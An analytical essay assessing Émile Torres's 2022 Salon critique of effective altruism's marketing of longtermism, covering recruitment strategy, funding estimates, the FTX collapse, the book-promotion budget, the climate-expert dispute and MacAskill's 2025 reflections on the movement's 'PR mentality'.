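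In *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals* (2016), Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, looked at how free-market economists went from outcasts to the dominant school in about forty years. The article also appeared on the movement's main website. Torres fairly reports Vaughan's disclaimer about not endorsing neoliberal policies, but leaves out the article's warnings. Vaughan wrote that the neoliberals had been lucky, that business interests may have co-opted them, that their support for regimes like Pinochet's had badly damaged their reputation, and that their faith in markets may have contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

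One of the article's main lessons also conflicts with Torres's picture of a movement hiding its vision. Vaughan thought that effective altruists had so far lacked "the courage to be Utopian" and might do well to describe the world they wanted, provided they were careful. In a passage that would have suited Torres better, Vaughan suggested that the neoliberals may have known the difference between their public claims and what the evidence supported, and gave this as a reason not to assume that blind faith had led them astray.

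Readers of the article argued about whether strategy mattered. One wondered if neoliberalism had simply described the world more accurately. Another replied with the example of the doctor who discovered that handwashing prevents infection, left his students to write it up, failed to convince his colleagues and died in an asylum. A third noted that handwashing caught on a few decades later anyway. Patients kept dying during those decades, so the story is a decent argument for taking persuasion seriously, though it would equally justify promoting a mistaken idea whose supporters were just as sure of it.

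The guidance on journalists gives Torres less support. Torres says that the Centre's *Advice for Responding to Journalists* is meant to control the movement's image, and quotes its advice not to "oversell" effective altruism and to be gracious about other approaches to doing good, but this is poor evidence that the movement oversells itself. Torres adds that critical articles like theirs are "flagged" so that leaders can decide whether to respond. That procedure comes from *EA will likely get more attention soon*, a forum post by Julia Wise of the Centre, written before MacAskill's book came out. Wise invited readers to send in any new media piece about the movement, whether friendly or hostile. She told people who wanted to answer criticism themselves that it "may not be worth fanning the flames". A journalist commented that the Centre's guide was sound and did not demonise the profession.

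Wise's post confirms that public relations had become a serious concern. Several organisations were working with a communications firm to decide which audiences to reach and which ideas to convey. But she wrote that for several years most of them had sought little or no media coverage. Some effective altruists thought this was a mistake. In *Revisiting EA's media policy*, a forum user regretted keeping a journalist out of a hotel for effective altruists, which had left him with less to write about and presumably annoyed him.

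Torres could have found better evidence in how local organisers treat newcomers. *Transparency for improving weird feelings around community* gives second-hand accounts of introductory talks that followed a script, organisers who logged their conversations in a spreadsheet, and events that led people through the ideas "on a path from least to most weird". It presents some of these accounts with more confidence than others, and recommends being open with newcomers about such practices. If organisers did arrange events this way, some recruits got to know and like the community before they heard its stranger ideas.

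### The share of the world's wealth

Torres's list of the movement's methods ends with "ultimately 'maximizing the fraction of the world's wealth controlled by longtermists.'" The quoted phrase comes from *Movement building and investing to give later*, a forum post published no later than August 2020. Longtermists were then debating whether to give their money away soon or invest it and give more later. The post's writer, who was not an economist, thought the debate was missing something.

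The argument has two premises, which the writer calls plausible. One is that increasing the share of the world's population with longtermist values is "comparably important" to increasing longtermists' share of its wealth. The other is that many people will become open to longtermism only through slow contact with other longtermists, and that money cannot convert them. If both are true, longtermists may want to invest their money only if they expect to be able to use it later to create new longtermists. If spending can do this now but won't in the future, they should spend now.

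In a simple model, the aim is to have as many longtermists as possible at some critical time. Each year the number of people open to persuasion grows in proportion to the number of longtermists, and each conversion costs a fixed amount. Suppose there are 100 longtermists, every ten of them make one more person receptive each year, and nobody is receptive at the start. They can then convert only ten people in the first year and eleven in the second, however much money they have. Early recruits are therefore valuable because they make later ones possible. Even in this model, the writer notes, a large part of the money should often be invested.

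Torres first quotes the premises almost in full and keeps the "if", so an attentive reader can see that the phrase about wealth is half of a comparison. Torres's summary a few lines later omits the other half and the condition. Torres thus uses a post whose point was that longtermists were thinking too much about money as evidence that money is what they ultimately want. But Torres's next sentence calls money important because it "is what makes everything else possible", which would make it a means rather than an end.

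Torres didn't invent the goal of gaining a larger share of the world's wealth, however. *Movement building and investing to give later* takes it for granted that longtermists should want this, and so did others in the debate about when to give. In a passage Torres doesn't use, the writer knew of no good way to spend money to turn leading politicians into longtermists, but thought that if the movement grew large, "the children of longtermists could hold key positions". Torres finds the talk of wealth and of "susceptible" people "somewhat slimy", and many readers will agree. The post shows how some longtermists discussed influence among themselves, but one tentative post about the timing of donations can't show what the whole movement is for.

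### Committed funding and the Longtermism Fund

Torres writes that effective altruism has "a staggering $46.1 billion in committed funding". The figure appears to come from *Is effective altruism growing?*, which puts the money committed to the movement at around $46 billion, based on "some rough guesses". By its estimate, the total had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, with much of the growth in 2020 and 2021.

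The movement was certainly rich in September 2022, but the $46 billion was an estimate of what donors would give in future, not cash that organisations already held. It also covered effective altruism as a whole, including work on poverty and animals. At the $400 million or so a year that Crary reports, $46 billion would last over a century. Donors can also lose their fortunes before giving them away, as Bankman-Fried did when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed two months after the essay came out.

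Torres next complains that effective altruists often end their pitches by asking for donations to their own organisations. Torres cites a tweet in which MacAskill said that readers of his book often asked him what they could do. For some of them, he wrote, the answer was to donate, and he was happy that he could point them to the Longtermism Fund. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded, runs the fund. Torres then quotes the podcaster Paris Marx, who paraphrased the pitch as "You can start by giving me money!"

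The words Torres quotes don't mention the connection, and MacAskill should have mentioned it if he didn't do so elsewhere. But Marx's joke suggests that the money goes to MacAskill, and Torres offers no evidence of that. The tweet presents the fund as help for people who don't know where to donate, and founders of charities usually recommend their own.

A more general concern is that the movement's own calculations tended to favour it. Cotton-Barratt estimated the dollar value of a new recruit. He supposed that the movement was gaining ten people a day, so one extra person would bring its future growth forward by a tenth of a day. He cut this to a fortieth of a day because recruitment takes many steps. He guessed that the movement would eventually do $10 billion of good work a year, which made a fortieth of a day worth about $700,000. After further deductions, he settled on $300,000 per recruit,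 while assuming that the average member was then contributing $5,000 a year.

Torres accused Ord of pulling a number out of a hat, and Cotton-Barratt said cheerfully that his own numbers were "basically pulled out of my head". Still, people who believe even roughly in such a figure can easily justify spending on recruitment, and they are usually the people who run it. Because they may be sincere, a donor would want someone outside the movement to check the calculations.

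Torres also says that effective altruists worried about the "optics" of self-promotion like MacAskill's tweet. The first post they quote, Rosenfeld's (2022) *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, was instead about how freely the movement spent its new money, which people often saw as "wasteful and self-serving". Its title pairs the worry about image with one about the movement's thinking. Rosenfeld began by saying that the spending was probably very good overall and that he wasn't confident that his concerns called for much change. Torres's other source, a July 2022 forum post titled *How EA Is Perceived Is Crucial to Its Future Trajectory*, was plainly about image, and warned that a "toxic public perception" would reduce the movement's resources.

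### Pressure on critics

In the last part of the essay, Torres argues that effective altruists welcome only "the criticisms that they like" and try to censor the rest. The main example is a 2021 paper in which Zoe Cremer, a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the political scientist Luke Kemp criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach". Torres finds this approach most clearly in Bostrom's work.

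In a forum post that Torres quotes, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper she and her co-author had ever written. She said they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether it would upset the people they criticised. Some senior scholars tried to prevent publication, telling them privately that criticising central figures in the movement could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of how negatively a reviewer would react was how much the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

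This first-hand testimony from a researcher at one of longtermism's main institutions is the most serious evidence in the essay. The scholars were predicting what funders would do, and nothing Torres quotes shows that Open Philanthropy threatened anyone or withheld a grant. But researchers who believe such a prediction may keep quiet even if it is wrong, especially if they have few other sources of funding. The remark about reviewers is harder to interpret. Committed effective altruists may have disliked the paper out of loyalty, or because they knew the arguments well and thought the paper got them wrong.

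Cremer later met MacAskill about what had happened. Torres quotes the New Yorker's report that she felt he "had listened perfunctorily and done nothing", although he was the leader who had given her the most hope. She wrote on Twitter that his role was to be the normal, charming one who "onboards skeptics", and that talking to him had felt like talking to "the PR shopfront". He had seemed to her uninterested in her ideas for curbing hero-worship and making decisions more robust. Torres gives only her side of the meeting. If she was right, MacAskill failed to act on a serious complaint, but that is different from trying to silence her.

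Torres also quotes David Pearce, an effective altruist who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998. Pearce wrote that Torres was "correct" to speak of effective altruists whom others had "intimidated, silenced, or 'canceled'". Pearce was endorsing an article by Torres, as Singer had done, and the quoted sentence gives no examples. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who has published a critique of the movement, told Torres in 2021 that some people in effective altruism and existential risk seem "willing to say whatever will achieve their goals", whether or not they believe it.

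Knutsson's accusation goes well beyond the strategy documents. Cotton-Barratt and Vaughan discuss what to emphasise and whom to win over, but neither recommends saying things one doesn't believe. Knutsson may have had real cases in mind, but he gives no names or examples, so a reader can't tell how many people he meant or what they said.

Effective altruists also disagreed in public about Torres. Months before the Salon essay, one reader commented under *EA will likely get more attention soon* that Torres's rhetoric was nasty, but that Torres knew the movement's ideas in detail and reported them fairly accurately, though with misleading omissions. This reader worried that unfair attacks would make effective altruists less receptive to the legitimate objections made alongside them. Another replied that Torres distorted the truth enough to give readers false beliefs about the movement.

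Cremer published her account on the EA Forum, where Rosenfeld also posted his worries about spending. Torres says that the site is not meant to be public-facing, but when a user asked in November 2022 what journalists were allowed to quote, Shakeel Hashim answered, under *Media attention on EA (again)*, that everything posted there is public. A movement bent on suppressing criticism would be unlikely to leave so much of it online. But an open forum does little about the trouble Cremer and Kemp had, which came before publication and in private, from colleagues who were thinking about grants. Forum users may also receive some critics better than others. Rosenfeld, whose post received 568 points, accepted that the spending was probably good, while Cremer and Kemp were criticising ideas on which much of the field had been built.

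## Replies and later evidence, 2022 to 2026

No effective altruist seems to have published a full-length reply to *Selling "longtermism"*. The long answers by Belfield and Balwit came out in 2021 and concern Torres's earlier work. The forum reader who had urged a response in Salon also questioned MacAskill's policy of leaving clear misrepresentation alone, asking to whom it would be clear. If only effective altruists could tell that an article was misleading, the reader thought, the policy was too convenient an excuse for ignoring critics. The reader added that no effective altruist had yet answered Torres in a mainstream outlet. The September essay got no such answer either, so most of its readers never learned which of its quotations were fair and which left out something important.

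Torres continued to make the case in *Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch w/ Émile P. Torres* (Marx, 2022), a 20 October interview about the effort to sell effective altruism and longtermism to the public. Marx had supplied the essay's joke about giving MacAskill money, so the interview was sympathetic and did little to test Torres's argument.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in mid-November 2022. In December, Torres described what had happened in *The Grift Brothers*, published in Truthdig. The exchange had secretly moved roughly $10 billion of its customers' funds to Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In March 2024, a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to pay $11 billion.

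Journalists had portrayed Bankman-Fried as a humble tycoon who slept on bean bags in his office, lived with nine roommates and drove an old Corolla. Torres contrasted this with a $40 million penthouse in the Bahamas, private jets and a local property portfolio worth perhaps $300 million. The contrast illustrates the essay's warning better than most of the essay's own examples, because the public image of one of the movement's most famous donors was badly misleading. But Torres hadn't seen through that image either, and the Salon essay had counted Bankman-Fried's fortune among the movement's successes.

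The false image would count against the movement's candour if its leaders repeated it knowing it was false. Torres writes that effective altruists, MacAskill among them, consistently presented this humble lifestyle to the public, but quotes no statement by MacAskill about how Bankman-Fried lived. Crary has a more promising lead, a Semafor report that an effective altruist group had debated Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018, four years before the collapse. She also describes the close ties between the movement and Bankman-Fried. MacAskill advised the FTX Future Fund, which had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another organisation he advised. He and four other advisers resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing. People in that position had a strong incentive not to scrutinise their donor closely, but that isn't evidence that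 anyone knew about the fraud.

Bankman-Fried's deception of his exchange's customers doesn't explain why MacAskill preferred the weaker definition of longtermism in 2019, or why *What We Owe the Future* says so little about digital people. Bankman-Fried could have deceived them whether or not the book was candid. Crary, who is at least as hostile to longtermism as Torres, calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event".

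After FTX collapsed, MacAskill tweeted that the movement had for years emphasised integrity, honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints. Torres replied that even this talk was strategic, and quoted Cotton-Barratt's advice about presenting the movement as something society regards as good. This reasoning leaves effective altruists no way to clear themselves, because it treats disregard for ordinary morality as a lack of integrity and praise for it as image management. Torres is more persuasive in recalling that MacAskill had defended working for a petrochemical company in order to give the money away. His tweet gave no indication of how willing he had been to argue against common-sense morality.

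FTX's collapse also made the essay's figure of $46.1 billion in committed funding look less reliable. By December, Torres was writing that much of the money had come from Bankman-Fried. According to Crary, MacAskill had given a lower estimate of $30 billion on the EA Forum in May 2022, four months before the essay appeared.

### What the book's promotion cost

The best-known figure from the dispute, a promotional budget of roughly $10 million for MacAskill's book, does not appear in the Salon essay. Torres gave it in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published on 22 November 2022. Torres was more cautious in a December article for Truthdig, citing one unnamed person "with direct knowledge of the matter" who said that MacAskill's team had "floated" a ceiling of $10 million, thanks partly to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.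 The same person said that MacAskill had hired several PR firms, one of them for $12,000 a month.

Readers did not always distinguish a suggested spending ceiling from a budget, or a budget from actual spending. One commenter under the Bulletin essay asked, "How'd this guy get $10,000,000 to promote his book?"

A sceptic on the EA Forum calculated that a PR firm charging $12,000 a month would cost $72,000 over six months, so a team would have to hire nearly 140 such firms to spend $10 million. The sceptic suspected that someone had added a zero or two. At that rate, PR firms alone could hardly have used up the money, but campaigns also pay for advertising, and Piper remembers advertisements for this book everywhere.

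The nearest thing to a settled figure is in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022). Effective Ventures was the new name of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and the Forethought Foundation, the project responsible for publishing and marketing MacAskill's book. In the year to 30 June 2022, Forethought spent £1,660,504 (a little over $2 million) on marketing, nearly two-thirds of its direct costs. The accounts do not show how much of this went on the book, though marketing it was one of Forethought's main objectives that year. Forethought finished the year about £2.1 million in deficit, which a later grant covered.

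The accounting year ended six weeks before the American release, so its accounts leave out the launch. The next year's accounts, in Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2023), are also incomplete because they no longer include the finances of the charity's American sister organisation, which had paid for some of the earlier marketing. The whole campaign therefore probably cost more than $2 million, but the accounts neither support nor rule out the figure of $10 million.

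Some smaller sums are public. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz co-founded, gave $75,617 to reimburse student organisers in the United States who bought copies of the book for reading groups and events, and a companion grant to the British charity added $37,128. It also gave $80,500 for an essay contest about the book. Its grants to promote Ord's *The Precipice* two years earlier totalled $38,350, though that book may have had other backers.

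Even $2 million is a lot to spend on marketing a book of moral philosophy. One forum user found it odd to spend millions on this one when they thought *The Precipice* was much better. Another found the book's discussion of AI risk confused but considered heavy marketing reasonable for an author who believed in what he had written. The charity Effective Ventures reported in its published accounts that the book had "sold well and was effective at promoting the messages" of effective altruism and longtermism. This supports Torres's description of the launch as part of a movement's outreach.

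Torres also used the budget to make a more personal accusation. MacAskill had said on The Daily Show that he gives away half his income, and the audience applauded. Torres argued that he misled them by not mentioning the millions available to promote his work. But the campaign money was not MacAskill's income, and Effective Ventures, where he was a trustee, paid its trustees nothing that year. The campaign may well have raised his standing, and probably his sales, but his donations were still a personal sacrifice.

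### The dispute over the climate experts

The Bulletin essay also led to the angriest exchange of this period. Torres contended that MacAskill's team had never consulted five of the climate experts thanked in the book. John Halstead, who had worked on the book and written a long report on climate change, objected in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists* (2022), posted on the EA Forum. He wrote that an editor had asked the team about the claim before publication, and that the team had replied that it had consulted four of the five. According to Halstead, the fifth had been too busy to give feedback and was credited by mistake, and the team had consulted around 106 experts in all.

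The Bulletin published the claim anyway, with an editor's note giving the team's side, and then tweeted the claim. It declined to correct the claim or apologize, arguing that the note gave readers balance. Halstead thought this absurd, since a magazine could then print any falsehood as long as it included the denial.

Halstead's argument is stronger. An editor's note is not enough to support an accusation of research misconduct, and the tweet did not have even that. He said he could provide evidence that the four consultations took place, though the letter does not include it. A forum reader agreed that the Bulletin owed the team an apology but thought Halstead had overstated parts of his case. Halstead had complained that Torres sent the book's advisers a misleading email claiming that the team had lied. The reader pointed out that the one email Halstead linked to did not contain that claim.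 Halstead answered that several recipients had contacted the team and that some of their emails did repeat the false claim.

The row drew attention away from a more useful criticism of MacAskill's book, made by a commenter under the Bulletin essay. MacAskill had guessed that farming would still be possible in most regions after fifteen degrees of warming, because temperatures would not pass the lethal limits for crops. The commenter agreed with Torres's criticism of this passage, arguing that the lethal limit, around 45 to 47°C, is the wrong test because heat of only 30 to 34°C during flowering can destroy almost the whole yield even if the plant survives. According to the commenter, this was the main point of MacAskill's own source. The commenter also objected to Torres's statement that longtermist writing leaves readers with a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis, and quoted Torres's own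 sources against it. One of them, from 80,000 Hours, warns that climate change could destabilise society and put millions into poverty.

If that is right, the book contained a serious mistake on a subject where MacAskill had thanked many experts. He notes in the acknowledgements that his advisers don't necessarily agree with him, but the long list of names may still have reassured readers too much.

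One forum user, commenting under Halstead's letter, advised effective altruists not to read Torres at all, citing a history of "quote mining and misrepresentation", and would rather not have heard about the article. Someone else disagreed, having used the letter to warn acquaintances in Hannover, where Torres was a doctoral student. Anyone who took the first user's advice could easily have missed the point about rice, though ignoring a critic is not censorship and people are entitled to protect their time.

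### Independent accounts and the TESCREAL thesis

Other critics reached parts of Torres's conclusion in different ways. Crary remarks in a footnote that MacAskill defends weak longtermism in work for the public but champions the strong version in scholarly writing. This is accurate and is one of Torres's main complaints. However, Crary thanks Torres for correspondence, so she did not reach the point entirely independently.

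Crary's own argument does not depend on the difference between the two versions. She objects that effective altruists assess actions from an abstract, impartial standpoint, adding up well-being wherever it occurs. She thinks they cannot recognise injustice this way, because understanding why a group suffers requires knowing the history of the institutions that harm it. In her view, longtermism has the same fault and extends it to people who do not exist yet. She argues that rich donors like this approach because it presents them as saviours and leaves the source of their wealth unexamined.

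Crary also disagrees with Torres about motives. Torres sees a grift, but Crary thinks many longtermists, including some of the donors, are sincerely committed to what they take to be a uniquely important enterprise. She does not think their sincerity excuses them. Her criticism would still hold if every longtermist had always been candid, whereas the Salon essay would lose most of its force.

The research closest to the essay's subject is a 2023 paper by Mollie Gleiberman of the University of Antwerp, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*. Gleiberman argues that from the beginning the movement presented global poverty to the public and new recruits, while its core members were already concerned with AI and existential risk. This is a better version of Torres's charge than the argument about marketing and manipulation, because it compares what the movement told different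 audiences over many years. But Gleiberman describes the agenda on AI and existential risk as hidden in plain sight, and much of the evidence comes from what effective altruists published, so newcomers could have found it, though many would not have known to look.

In 2024, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published *The TESCREAL bundle* in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap in their members and ideals, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and help explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. While Torres had questioned in the Salon essay whether longtermists were honest about their vision, *The TESCREAL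 bundle* takes that vision as known and examines where it came from and whom it serves.

Critics complained in 2021 that Torres conflated longtermism, Bostrom's transhumanism and total utilitarianism, and the wider target raises the same problem. Someone who gives to malaria charities because of Singer belongs to one of the seven movements and may reject the other six. Gebru and Torres can reply that they are describing an influential network in which many people do hold several of these views, though this defense is stronger for Bostrom than for the ordinary donor.

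### MacAskill on the "PR mentality"

Three years after the essay, MacAskill himself criticised the movement's concern with its image. His forum post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), based on a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders, argued that effective altruists should devote much more effort to preparing society for advanced AI. In one section, he wrote that after FTX the core of the movement adopted a "PR mentality", by which he meant the habit of asking what was good for the brand instead of which ideas were true and important and how to spread them.

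He thought this had failed even as public relations. After a couple of years of talk about improving the brand, the main results he saw were duller discussion online and more people who regarded effective altruism as a thing of the past. The PR experts he had dealt with generally added little and made communication sound like PR, which put almost everyone off. He also called the mentality "corrosive to EA's soul". He argued that people who stop concentrating on what is true will work on the wrong things, and that because some causes do vastly more good than others, they could lose nine-tenths of their impact through a slightly wrong focus.

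MacAskill, a founder of the movement, concedes something to Torres in the post. He wrote that in the past "there was a hope that with careful brand management" almost everyone could come to like the movement. Torres had said much the same in 2022, more harshly. MacAskill also had the sense that the movement's communications staff wanted to "downplay or shy away from" its focus on AI, which resembles the essay's charge that the movement conceals ideas that might put people off.

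MacAskill did not concede that the movement had deceived anyone, and he dated the PR mentality to the period after FTX, which is later than anything in the essay. He mostly complained that effective altruists had become timid. In a footnote, he also defended much of what Torres had attacked, writing that caring about the truth is compatible with thinking about how people will react to different phrasings and choosing words that put ideas "in their best light". By that standard, he did nothing wrong in 2019 when he picked the definition of longtermism that more people would accept.

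Part of his case is about public relations. He argued that effective altruists would be controversial whatever they did, so a little more controversy would hurt them less than before. He attributed this to FTX, the left's hostility to billionaires, the right's reaction to a California AI bill and the technology industry's anger over the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A movement with a good reputation to protect could use the same reasoning to justify keeping quiet. His other argument, that image management makes people worse at finding the truth, applies to popular movements too, and is the better reason to trust the change if it lasts.

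The post discusses strange ideas more openly than the book does. MacAskill's list of causes for the movement includes the welfare of digital minds, the economic and political rights of AI systems, and the governance of space. He also recalled a June 2022 post in which Claire Zabel, who investigated grants for Open Philanthropy, advised recruiters to talk more about existential risk and transformative technology and less about effective altruism and longtermism. So in the summer of the book launch, at least one influential person was recommending that the movement lead with its more startling claims. By 2025 MacAskill thought others had taken this too far. But he also wrote that someone with ordinary concern for future generations could accept most of his new programme without being a longtermist.

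Reactions on the forum were mixed. One reader thought he had overemphasised intellectual excitement, and pointed to practical successes such as the $310 million that the charity evaluator GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. A post titled *EA needs organic optics, not 'no' optics* followed on 16 October. Another commenter thought the movement was broken, perhaps beyond repair, and wanted a broader one, less devoted to intellectual debate, in which members could see who was in charge and how to hold them accountable for bad behaviour. His post criticised PR but had little to say about such concerns, which Cremer had taken to MacAskill before the Salon essay appeared.
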